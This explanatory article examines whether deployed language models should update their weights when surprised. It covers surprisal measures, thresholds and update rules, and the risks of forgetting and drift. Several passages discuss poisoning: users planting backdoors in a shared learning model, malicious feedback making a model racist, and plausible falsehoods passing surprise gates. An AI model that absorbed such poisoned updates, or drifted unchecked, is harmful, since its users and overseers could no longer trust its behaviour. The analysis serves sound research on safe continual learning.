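# Should a deployed model update its weights on surprise? Gated online learning, its stability costs and unsupervised drift

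## What changes when a released model keeps learning

In online learning, a model keeps updating its weights as new data arrive, whereas ordinary training works through a fixed collection of data and then stops. Gated online learning allows an update only when a condition is met. Here the condition is surprise, meaning that the model predicted badly what came next. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini instead have weights that are fixed before testing and release, and that stay unchanged until a new version replaces the model.

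### Weights, training and release

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the units after it. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random.

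Training moves the weights. A training program feeds the model a passage, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came, and computes an error, the loss, which is high when that probability was low. Calculus then supplies a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. A gradient step moves every weight a little way against its slope,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope,

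where the learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. After the step the model gives the passage a slightly higher probability than it did before. Nothing in this arithmetic ties it to a laboratory. The same step works on a message that a customer typed a second ago.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets a developer update a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of about 16.8 million weights, LoRA trains two thin blocks, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two thin blocks contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as the original block. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for a small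 change but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle manual.

Most developers first train a model at length on general text, then more briefly to shape its conduct, including which requests it refuses. They then freeze the weights, test the frozen model and release it, usually with a published account of the tests. This order is convenient because users get the same weights that passed the tests. Jain (2025) observed in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from the code-editor company Cursor, that most providers release a named model every few months. The practice continued in late 2026. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 with a model card, the customary report on a new model's tests. He had noted the same of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *AI #194*.

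### Context, temporary updates and persistent updates

People say that a chatbot has "learned" something in several different situations, and in the most common one its weights do not change. Instead, a user puts a document into the context window, which is the text the model can read at once, or a program fetches passages from a database and adds them there, which is called retrieval. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about a 300-page book. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude also work this way. Software condenses old conversations into a profile and inserts that text at the start of the next one. If the text is deleted, the model loses what it "learned". The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients who cannot form new memories rely on diaries and notebooks.

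A temporary update changes weights only for the length of a request or session. Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, puts a small memory network beside the main model. As the model reads, the memory network takes gradient steps on the incoming text and stores the surprising parts, while the main model stays frozen. Weights that a network updates as it reads are called fast weights. Once the server discards them, the next session starts from the released model, so errors from the last session don't carry over.

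When an update to the weights persists, the next update starts from the changed weights, so both lessons and errors accumulate. Drift is the accumulated change in behaviour that nobody chose or approved, and it cannot happen in a model with frozen weights.

Persistent updates can go into a separate copy of the model for each user or into one model that everybody shares. A private copy confines a bad update to the customer whose data caused it, but it is expensive to serve because the hardware runs efficiently only when many requests pass through the same weights together. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel roughly calculates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sequences to run efficiently, and thinks that serving one person alone on a private copy might cost a hundred times more per unit of work. Adapters reduce this cost because all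 users still share the base model. A fully shared model avoids the problem and lets one customer's correction help every other customer, but it also spreads one customer's falsehood to the rest. Patel asks how a developer would keep users from planting backdoors, hidden behaviours that some trigger later sets off, in a base model that learns from all of them. After each update, the developer has only one new version of a shared model to test, whereas private copies produce as many versions as there are customers.

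### Forgetting

Both arrangements face catastrophic forgetting, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) define in *Introducing Nested Learning* as the case "where learning new tasks sacrifices proficiency on old tasks". Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to *Transformer*, there is some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

Training a network on a new passage can damage its other abilities because each weight serves many purposes. The same weights may be used for both French and chemistry. The gradient is computed from the new passage alone, so the update lowers the loss on that passage without accounting for what else those weights do. Developers mix old training text in with the new so that the gradient reflects both, but they then have to keep the old text and pay to train on it again.

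*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which Google researchers had a model learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. A standard model that learned both from its context lost much of its Manchu when it learned Kalamang. The researchers then gave the model blocks of weights that update at different speeds. With three speeds, it scored almost as well as it had when learning one language alone.

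Plasticity is how readily a model's weights change to learn something new, and stability is how well they preserve what it has already learned. A model with no plasticity keeps its Manchu but never learns Kalamang. If it instead takes large update steps on every Kalamang sentence, it learns the language quickly but overwrites its Manchu. The blocks that update at different speeds are an attempt to get some of both, with slow weights to preserve old knowledge and fast weights to acquire new knowledge. However, one test with two languages is much narrower than a year of customer use.

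### Why people want it, and why a gate appeals

The most obvious reason to update a released model's weights is that they hold only what was in its training data, so the model misses later events such as elections and discoveries. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested a method called Synapse on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could have already seen the answers. Synapse has a second model write news articles and questions about the events, then trains the original model on them. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Llama 3.1 reached 73.67% accuracy with Synapse, against 63.32% for one of the best rival methods, and Gemma 3 reached 79.07% against 53.73%. The gain was largest on questions that connect several events. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane, database lookup still worked better. Stale knowledge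 is therefore only a partial reason to change the weights, since retrieval works better for many facts and leaves the model unchanged.

Repeated mistakes are a stronger argument for continued learning. A user corrects the system, an engineer patches the prompt, and some weeks later the same sort of error returns. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* describes deployed systems that are often no better on day 500 than on day one. It adds that a firm that feeds its documents to the model at the start of every session pays to process the same pages repeatedly.

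A model that keeps learning could also adapt to a particular user or company. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), a profile of a startup, describes models that firms must guide repeatedly, as if they were new employees. The startup has an interest in that description, and its own product fits poorly with the argument for continued learning, because it refines the prompts sent to the large model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Patel gives a reason to think that written notes are not enough. In his example, students who have never touched a saxophone take turns trying to play, each after reading the notes of all the students before. However many students take a turn, no text will enable the last one to play well on the first attempt.

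Some well-informed people doubt that models need a special method for learning after release. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without one, and Mowshowitz thinks models could transform the world at their present level of learning. The saxophone analogy is persuasive for motor skills but less obviously so for office work, much of which people already pass on in writing.

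Even if a developer wants persistent updates, updating on everything would be a poor plan. Most of what a deployed model reads is routine, and text that it already predicts well yields slopes close to zero, so updating on that text teaches it almost nothing. By the usual rule of thumb, computing the slopes takes about twice the work of reading the text, so a model that updates on all its input does about three times the work of one that only reads. The extra work would be large for a model like Cursor's code-completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain. Each update could also damage the model. Transformer points out that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its training eventually.

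A surprise gate permits an update only when a measure of prediction error passes a threshold, or scales the update by the error. It is meant to limit the compute and risk of updating to inputs the model can learn from. Much of its appeal is that the signal takes almost no extra compute, since the model already calculates its probabilities, and that nobody has to label the input as useful or useless. But without that labeling, nobody has looked at the input before the weights change.

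### Where things stand in late 2026

Cursor provides the clearest public case of persistent updates from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model's work into a training signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and ships a new version as often as every five hours. The process has no surprise gate. It gathers the signal over billions of tokens, and Jackson and colleagues call the training objective so noisy that it takes large batches to make progress. An update triggered by one surprising message would have far less data to learn from.

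OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced anything comparable, but smaller firms sell tools for continual learning. Trajectory, an 18-person company valued by investors at $300 million, automatically retrains its customers' open models on feedback from their work. Its founders insist on keeping people in control of the process, Inc. Russia reports. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose core business is some version of continual learning. However, many such systems revise stored notes and instructions rather than weights. Gradient Flow considers routine weight updates harder and says teams should make them only if they have good answers on poisoned data, forgetting, audit and rollback (restoring an earlier copy of the weights after an update fails a test).

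Research has gone further than products. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) argues that existing models cannot move what they pick up in context into their long-term weights. It proposes a two-phase method, which is a research result with no associated product. As Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components while "awake". It then stops taking input, copies that information into new low-rank weights, and trains on examples it has generated. When the researchers taught the model one new language after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made it forget them. Google's own post on the method, from 27 October 2026, describes it as working within a fixed architecture and under training rules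 that people define.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint of 16 November in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 maths problems it had not seen. Every session began again from the original weights, so the experiment does not show what happens when edits accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve each model made this way.

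Some prominent AI researchers and executives expect continual learning to be solved soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it may prove less difficult than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December, no public release had clearly confirmed Douglas's prediction. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has estimated that the field is three to five big papers away from a solution. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has founded a company to build agents that keep learning.

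On the other side, Patel argued in June 2025 that the problem would stay unsolved for years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him about its importance. In his newer essay, Patel assumes a solution will come, but still writes of it in the future tense. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects human-level AI around 2028, but in April 2026 he listed continual learning among the problems researchers still have to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that Google's blocks of different speeds were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". When an investor asked Behrouz whether his results were enough, he said he doubted it. One reason for caution is that the largest model his group trained from scratch on that design had 1.3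 billion weights, a small fraction of a frontier model's.

These forecasts don't settle whether a developer who could release such a model should do so. For a model that updates its weights on surprise, the answer depends on whether surprise identifies the inputs worth learning from, and on whether any limits on the updates can keep the weights stable while still letting the model learn something useful. It also depends on what drifts as thousands of small updates accumulate, and on who checks the model after its weights have changed from the version that passed the tests.

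## How surprise is measured and what it cannot tell apart

A surprise gate compares a measure of surprise with a threshold, so its behaviour depends on which measure the designer picks. Some measures require no computation beyond processing the text, while one can only be approximated for large language models. The measures also differ in which inputs they count as surprising.

### Surprisal, for a token and for a passage

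The simplest measure is surprisal, which depends only on the probability p that the model gave to the token that came:

surprisal = −ln p.

The natural logarithm gives surprisal in nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, one with probability 0.01 has 4.61, and a certain token has zero. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) uses base-two logarithms, which give bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). Surprisal is the same quantity as the training loss, as the paper points out, so measuring it takes no extra computation.

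A single typing error can produce a very high surprisal, so designers usually average surprisal over a passage. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is then exp(−mean surprisal). *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) treats a claim as a candidate for learning when its mean surprisal is above 1.0 nat per token, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.37. *Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) uses a threshold of 1.65 nats, which corresponds to 0.19.

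Averaging surprise over a whole message can hide the one word that matters. Suppose a 100-token message corrects a single figure, and the model gave that figure a probability of 0.0001 and each of the other 99 tokens a probability of 0.9. The figure has a surprise of 9.21 nats, but the mean is only 0.20, so the gate stays shut. Metales and Grabenheinrich avoid this by averaging only over the answer, such as the town in a sentence about where someone was born. Their data are already split into prompt and answer, but customers' messages are not.

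The average also depends on how the software cuts text into tokens. If a word with probability 0.01 is one token, its surprise is 4.61 nats per token. If another model gives the word the same probability but splits it into three tokens, the average is 1.54. A threshold of 2 would admit the word in one model and reject it in the other, so a gate designer has to choose the unit over which surprise is measured. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, criticise studies of human reading for leaving this choice implicit, and want researchers to state their unit and treat tokenisation as an implementation detail.

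### From surprisal to the size of the update

Some designs measure how much an input would change the weights. They use the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. At the model's output, this norm is almost the same signal as surprisal.

Before it produces probabilities, the network gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, called a logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities,

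p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

so the loss on the token y that came is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j).

The slope of L with respect to a logit is p_i for each wrong token and p_y − 1 for the right one, so the gradient on the logits is the predicted distribution minus the one-hot answer (1 for the right token and 0 for all others).

With p short for p_y, the right token adds (1 − p)² to the squared norm. The wrong tokens share the remaining probability, 1 − p, and add the sum of their squared probabilities. That sum is close to zero when thousands of tokens share the probability evenly, and reaches (1 − p)² when a single wrong token has all of it. The norm therefore lies between about 1 − p and √2(1 − p).

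| Probability of the token that came | Surprisal (nats) | Gradient norm on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 to 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

The gradient norm at the output rises with surprisal and then levels off. A token at 9.21 nats has twice the surprisal of one at 4.61, but its gradient norm is only about 1% larger. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022), a review of measures from neuroscience and reinforcement learning, calls 1 − p the state prediction error, where p is the probability the model gave to what it observed. The review proves that this error always rises with surprisal, so the two rank inputs identically. The gradient norm adds a little information about confidence, since it is up to 41%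 larger when the model put all its probability on one wrong token than when it spread that probability over many.

The gradient norm over all the weights doesn't depend on surprisal alone. Each layer scales the error signal as it passes back through the network, so two tokens with equal surprisal can produce different gradients. Across a passage, opposing gradients partly cancel. These differences might be informative, but measuring them requires computing the gradient for every weight. A surprisal gate can skip that computation for inputs it rejects, whereas a gate based on the full gradient norm needs it for every input.

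The reconstruction error of fast weights can serve as a measure of surprise. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026), a retraction and post-mortem of an earlier design, describes fast weights that learn to reproduce one internal vector, v, from the model's input. If their output is z, the surprise is the squared distance ‖z − v‖². Measuring it takes no extra computation, because the fast weights already need this error for their own update. Its gradient at the output, 2(z − v), grows without limit in proportion to the distance between z and v. Lugosch, Nowrouzezahrai and Meyer (2020), in *Surprisal-Triggered Conditional Computation with Neural Networks*, note that squared error is itself a form of surprisal, since −ln p is half the squared distance plus a constant when predictions follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Because the fast weights start each text unadapted,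 everything near the beginning has a high error, and unusual tokens there do not stand out.

### Surprise that training cannot remove

A random hexadecimal digit has 16 equally likely values, so even a perfect predictor gives the correct one a probability of 1/16, which is a loss of ln 16, or 2.77 nats. With further training a model can memorise one serial number, but its loss on the next product's number will again be 2.77 nats per digit. A gate with a fixed threshold of 1 nat will therefore keep opening on new serial numbers and tracking codes for as long as the model is in service.

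The resulting updates are also large. When the model assigns every digit a probability of 1/16, the gradient norm on the logits is 0.97. These gradients average to zero over many digits because the predicted distribution is already correct, but each step pushes the weights in a random direction.

Whether surprise is reducible depends on the model as well as the text. In Swamynathan's experiments, a small model of 15.8 million weights had to repeat eight random decimal digits from earlier in the text. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, per digit. The model's loss was 2.31 nats per digit, and it fell only to 2.24 when the researcher placed the digits in a special memory for the model. A model that could look up the digits properly would have had almost no loss.

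Chang and colleagues trained five models of 124 million weights from different random starts and tested each on a million tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints. A token's surprisal late in training correlated at 0.98 between runs, so the same tokens were hard in every run. Predictions for hard tokens also fluctuated more late in training (a correlation of 0.46) and more often got worse after improving (0.62), although some of the link comes from how the researchers defined these measures. The results suggest that a surprisal gate would concentrate its updates where predictions are least stable, but they come from initial training, and updates after release may behave differently.

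Entropy looks like a cheap correction. It is the average surprisal that the model's own probabilities imply before the answer arrives:

entropy = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i.

Computing entropy requires no observed answer and no second reading. Entropy alone is a poor gate, because a model that puts 0.99 on one wrong token and 0.01 on the right one has an entropy of only 0.06 nats. Subtracting entropy from surprisal works better, because that confident error then scores 4.55 nats, while a random digit scores zero if the model gives all ten digits equal probability.

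The subtraction fails when the model is uncertain about a fact it could learn. Suppose a woman was born in one of 16 towns and the model gives each town a probability of 1/16. When the town appears in the text, surprisal and entropy are both 2.77, so the difference is zero, as it was for the digit. But her birthplace will be the same the next time she is mentioned, so it is worth learning. Metales and Grabenheinrich used test facts of this kind. They invented people and drew each person's attributes, such as birthplace and profession, from pools of 12 to 18 values. No formula that uses only the predicted probabilities can distinguish the birthplace from the digit, because the probabilities are identical.

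### Measuring the change in belief

Modirshanechi and colleagues begin with someone who expects sun and opens the curtains on snow. The snow may be surprising because the prediction failed, or because it changes how far the person trusts the forecast. Surprisal measures the failed prediction. Bayesian surprise measures the change in belief, as a divergence between beliefs before and after the observation:

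Bayesian surprise = Σ_θ before(θ) × ln[before(θ) / after(θ)],

where θ runs over the possible states of the world. If those states do not change over time, this equals the average surprisal across them, weighted by the earlier beliefs, minus the ordinary surprisal.

The digit and the birthplace both have a surprisal of 2.77 nats, but they can change a learner's beliefs by different amounts. Take an ideal learner that starts by treating every possible set of digit frequencies as equally plausible. The first hexadecimal digit changes its beliefs by 0.55 nats. After 1,600 digits, 100 of each kind, the next one changes them by 0.005 nats, though its surprisal is the same. For the birthplace, suppose the learner trusts a town registry to be right nine times in ten. The registry's entry raises one town's probability from 1/16 to 0.9, which changes the learner's beliefs by 1.93 nats.

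A false entry in that registry would also score 1.93, because Bayesian surprise measures how far beliefs move regardless of whether they move towards the truth. Plain surprisal doesn't reliably separate true from false either. Choi found that it was nearly equal for real discoveries and plausible fabrications, and it is high for almost any lie about a fact the model knows.

A result from psycholinguistics seems to erase the distinction. As *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) recounts, Levy showed in 2008 that a word's surprisal equals the divergence between a reader's beliefs after and before the word. The beliefs in that proof concern hidden structures that include the words themselves. Reading a word w eliminates every structure without it and divides the probability of the others by p(w), so the divergence is −ln p(w). Even a random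 digit changes these beliefs, because the reader learns which digit it was. A gate therefore needs to count only changes to beliefs that will matter in later text. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) similarly objects that surprisal, as used in reading research, combines updates to every kind of hidden structure and underestimates the difficulty people have with sentences that lead them into the wrong grammatical analysis.

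Bayesian surprise requires a probability for every possible state, whereas a language model has one setting of its billions of weights. A developer could approximate Bayesian surprise with ten differently trained copies, averaging their surprisals and subtracting the surprisal of their averaged prediction. The result would be zero for random digits and above zero for a birthplace that the copies predicted differently. But reading would take about ten times as much computation, and the birthplace would also score zero if all ten copies spread their probability evenly over the 16 towns.

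Postdictive surprise, another measure in the review, compares predictions before and after the update. It is easier to compute for a language model, because it takes a trial gradient step on a copy of the model and one more reading of the input. But a step on a random digit also changes the prediction, so a high score can reflect memorising rather than learning.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem. An agent that earns reward for prediction error can end up in front of a television showing random static, because the static never becomes predictable. One remedy is to reward learning progress instead:

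learning progress = loss before the update − loss after it,

measured on fresh material from the same source. After a trial update on 50 serial numbers, the 51st still costs 2.77 nats per digit, so progress is zero. After an update on half of a new product manual, the loss on the other half should fall. The test takes a trial update plus two readings of the fresh material. It also needs fresh material to exist, and a lone sentence about someone's birthplace has no other half.

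Choi records a hint that takes much less compute and needs only a single reading, the drop ratio. It is the proportional fall in surprisal from the first third of a passage to the last, so a passage that goes from 3.0 nats to 1.8 has a ratio of 0.4. The ratio stays around zero for random digits, but a log file that repeats one serial number 20 times would show a large drop.

### Setting the threshold

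Setting a fixed threshold requires a sample of text that the model already predicts well. Choi's 20 familiar science passages averaged 1.25 nats of surprisal per token in a model with 14 billion weights, and 40 unfamiliar ones averaged about 2.2. The threshold of 1.65 classified every passage correctly. This result is encouraging, but it comes from 60 hand-picked passages in the natural sciences. Customers also send code, poems and misspelled notes in several languages, and a familiar poem could easily have higher surprisal per token than a new function in tidy code. An advantage of a fixed threshold is that the gate closes once the model has learned a passage, because the passage's surprisal falls below the threshold.

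A relative threshold follows the text. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, mark a token as surprising when its surprisal exceeds

T = μ + γσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a recent window and γ sets the sensitivity. (They call this Bayesian surprise, but the formula uses plain surprisal.) Their system uses the marks to divide long texts into episodes and leaves the weights alone. As a gate on updates, the rule would cope well with a long list of serial numbers, since the mean climbs to 2.77 and the digits stop standing out. It would treat a wholly new product manual the same way, which is a mistake. In boilerplate with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, it would open with γ = 1 for any token whose probability was below 0.82. *Worth Remembering* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots,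 uses the median and the typical distance from it, so that a few extreme moments do not distort the threshold.

Percentile thresholds fix how often the gate opens. Swamynathan's filter selects tokens whose error exceeds a smoothed 95th percentile and whose surrounding chunk meets a further condition. The percentile rule alone admits about one token in 20, whatever the stream contains, which makes the amount of computation predictable. But even on a day when every message was routine, the model would still update on the least routine 5%. If half of the day's text were new, at most a tenth of that new text would pass.

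Using a separate threshold for each domain avoids some of this. Lugosch and colleagues built a speech recogniser that uses surprisal to choose between a small network and a big one, and tuned it to run the big network on about half of the inputs. For a second dataset, where surprisal was much lower, they raised the target to 65%. Somebody had to notice the difference and choose the new target. A chatbot would need to identify the domain of every message, including complaints with code pasted into them.

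The scale of a surprise score can also mislead. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) scored the novelty of images by their similarity to stored ones and counted scores from 0.35 to 0.65 as partly familiar. Unrelated items had a similarity of about 0.72, well above zero, and a new image scored only 0.39, within the partly familiar range. After Mouchon rescaled the scores against pairs of unrelated concepts, familiar items scored about 0.14 and new ones about 1.0.

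Calibration can also become outdated when the weights change. Metales and Grabenheinrich use a second relative measure, which subtracts the surprisal of the model's preferred answer from that of the incoming claim. They hold back a claim if the gap is at least 6 nats per token, which makes the claim about 400 times less likely per token than the preferred answer. In a pilot, they computed the gap with the updated adapter and held back 46% of true claims, because training had made the adapter overconfident in recently learned patterns. Computing the gap with the original model solved the problem. They then kept the threshold of 6 for two other models and held back 32% and 33% of true new facts, compared with 27% for the first model. The threshold therefore transferred tolerably well within one artificial data stream.

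Overconfidence affects each kind of threshold differently. Suppose a few bad updates lower the probability of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.3. Its surprisal rises from 0.92 to 1.20 nats, which opens a gate fixed at 1 nat and allows more updates. A percentile gate keeps opening at its usual rate, so the growth in errors doesn't show up in its update count. Measuring surprisal with the original model would avoid both problems, but facts the updated model had already learned would still look new. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore use the current weights to judge novelty and the original weights to judge conflict, which requires an extra run of the original model for each claim.

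Bayes Factor surprise, a measure in the neuroscience review, could help detect such damage. It divides an observation's probability under the learner's initial beliefs by its probability under the current ones. If the released model stands in for the initial beliefs and the updated model for the current ones, a ratio above 1 means the released model predicted the text better. For a token with a loss of 1.0 nat in the released model and 3.0 in the updated one, the ratio is exp(2), or about 7.4. One high ratio may only mean that an old topic has come back. If ratios rise across many unrelated topics, the earlier updates have probably harmed the model and caused some of the surprise that now opens the gate.

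## Updating only when the error passes a threshold

A system with a measure of surprise and a threshold still needs a rule for what to do when an input passes that threshold. *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006) gives the clearest early rule, for linear classifiers, which are tiny compared with language models. The rule leaves the weights alone when the classifier already gets an example right by a safe margin, and otherwise makes the smallest change that achieves that margin. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and an example with two weights shows how a false correction can change them more than a true one.

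### The passive-aggressive rule

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. It multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x, whose sign is the prediction. The correct label y then arrives. The margin, y(w·x), is positive if the prediction was right, and grows as the score moves further from zero. The algorithm aims for a margin of at least 1, so its loss is

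loss = max(0, 1 − y(w·x)).

If the loss is zero, the weights stay as they are. If not, the algorithm computes

new w = w + τyx, where τ = loss / ‖x‖²

and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared numbers in the input. This is the shortest move that brings the margin to exactly 1.

With weights of (0.5, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the score is 0.5 and ‖x‖² is 2. If the label is +1, the prediction is right but the margin is only 0.5, so the loss is 0.5, τ is 0.25, and the new weights are (0.75, 0.25). If somebody instead mislabels the input as −1, the margin is −0.5, the loss is 1.5, τ is 0.75, and the new weights are (−0.25, −0.75). The false label moves the weights three times as far as the true one. It also lowers the score of a different input, (1, 0), from 0.5 to −0.25, so the classifier now puts that input in the wrong class.

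The algorithm can't distinguish a bad label from a bad prediction, and it moves furthest when the label most contradicts its prediction. Crammer and colleagues warn that one mislabelled example can cause several later mistakes, and they offer two gentler versions. The first caps τ at a constant C, which removes the extra pull of a very wrong label. With C = 0.1, the true label moves the weights to (0.6, 0.1) and the false one moves them equally far, to (0.4, −0.1), so the input (1, 0) stays in its class. The second version divides the loss by ‖x‖² + 1/(2C) instead of ‖x‖². At the same C, it gives steps of 0.071 for the true label and 0.214 for the false one. Both are much smaller than the original steps, but the false label still has three times the effect.

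To test the three versions, Crammer and colleagues generated 4,000 points in two clusters and flipped up to 30% of the labels. All three made similar numbers of mistakes when few labels were flipped, but the two gentler versions did better when many were. In a longer run of 10,000 points with 2% of labels flipped, learning was slow with C = 0.001, while C = 100 reduced errors quickly but gave worse results later. The data were artificial and two-dimensional, but the trade-off applies to any cap on an update, because the cap reduces how much the model learns from true corrections as well as the harm from false ones.

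If some fixed set of weights u would meet the margin on every example, the original rule's squared losses over the whole stream add up to at most ‖u‖²R², where R is the length of the longest input. Each wrong prediction adds at least 1 to that sum, so the rule makes at most ‖u‖²R² mistakes, however long the stream runs. Crammer and colleagues also prove looser bounds for streams that no fixed weights can fit. All these proofs require a score that is linear in the weights, which a language model doesn't have. A deployed chatbot also receives no label after its answer, only whatever the customer types next.

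### Waiting for a run of errors

A drift detector triggers an update when the model's error rate rises well above its usual level, rather than after a single error. "Drift" here means a change in the incoming data, not in the model. A common rule raises an alarm when the error rate is three standard deviations above normal. If a classifier normally gets 10% of its predictions wrong, it should make about 40 errors in a block of 400, with a standard deviation of 6, so the alarm goes off above 58. One mislabelled example adds only one error to the count, which is too few to trigger the alarm by itself. After an alarm, the system retrains on recent data, so each update draws on hundreds of examples.

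The drawback of a threshold is that a single correction never has any effect, however important it is. Changes that affect a small part of the traffic also go undetected. Suppose 2% of the predictions concern a tax rule that changed last week, and the classifier now gets all of them wrong. A block of 400 predictions then contains eight such cases and about 47 errors in total, which is well below the threshold.

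A detector also needs a way to identify which predictions were errors. A spam filter can use the messages that users move between folders. A chatbot could count messages with high surprisal instead, but then a week of messages in an unfamiliar dialect would trigger the detector even if the model answered them well.

### Training on surprising questions

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, decide for each input whether to train on it, using language models of 3 to 13 billion weights. Their method, TLM, trains a LoRA adapter on the incoming questions without using the correct answers. It trains on a question only if its perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal, is above e³ (about 20), which corresponds to a mean surprisal of 3 nats per token. Among the questions that pass, those with higher perplexity count for more in training.

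It isn't obvious why practising on a question should improve the answer. Hu and colleagues argue from the gradients. A small step that makes the question more probable changes the log-probability of the correct answer by roughly

learning rate × (gradient for the question · gradient for the answer),

where each gradient points in the direction that raises the log-probability. If the two point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive and the answer becomes more probable as well. The researchers computed this product for 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs and found that it was positive in 98.75% of them. This supports the claim on average, but a batch of 50 can easily hide individual questions whose answers became less probable. Nor can the step supply a fact that is in neither the question nor the weights. What it can do is make the model more fluent in the vocabulary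 of a field.

The table below gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer's.

| | No updates | Update on every question | Gate, learning first | Gate, learning while answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.2450 | 0.3190 | 0.3212 | 0.2787 |
| Agriculture | 0.0834 | 0.1255 | 0.1319 | 0.1579 |
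| Medicine | 0.1265 | 0.2326 | 0.2372 | 0.1340 |
| Finance | 0.2329 | 0.3222 | 0.3242 | 0.2455 |
| Gradient computations | 0 | 5,000 | 4,772 | 1,514 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the training itself rather than the gate, which skipped only 228 of 5,000 questions and added at most 0.0064 to any score. Even that may be slightly overstated, because Hu and colleagues chose the threshold after trying five values on these same four subjects. Their better evidence for a gate is a preliminary experiment in which training only on the least surprising questions sometimes made the model worse. They claim gains of at least 20% on specialist subjects, but in their results Llama 2 with 13 billion weights gains only 16% in finance.

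The last column is the closest to a deployed model. In that run, the model answered questions as they came and updated once every 100 questions. As the adapter learned, later questions became less surprising, and the gate excluded most of them from training. Scores were lower than in the other gated run on three of the four subjects, and the medical score was barely above the unadapted model's. The gate may not have caused the lower scores, since the model had to answer the early questions before it had learned much, and the paper reports no ungated version of this run. But the medical questions may have stopped being surprising before the answers improved. In that case, TLM's gate stopped the updates too soon, because it measures only how surprising the questions are.

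### Checking a passage before training on it

TLM trains on whatever passes its gate. Choi's Autolearn (April 2026) adds a check between the gate and the weight update. The first stage, a gate at 1.65 nats per token, separated 20 familiar science passages from 40 unfamiliar ones. The two groups' averages were 3.52 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). Half of the unfamiliar passages described real discoveries made after the model's training, and the other half were plausible falsehoods, with a mechanism swapped or a number exaggerated. The averages of these two halves were only 0.12 standard deviations apart.

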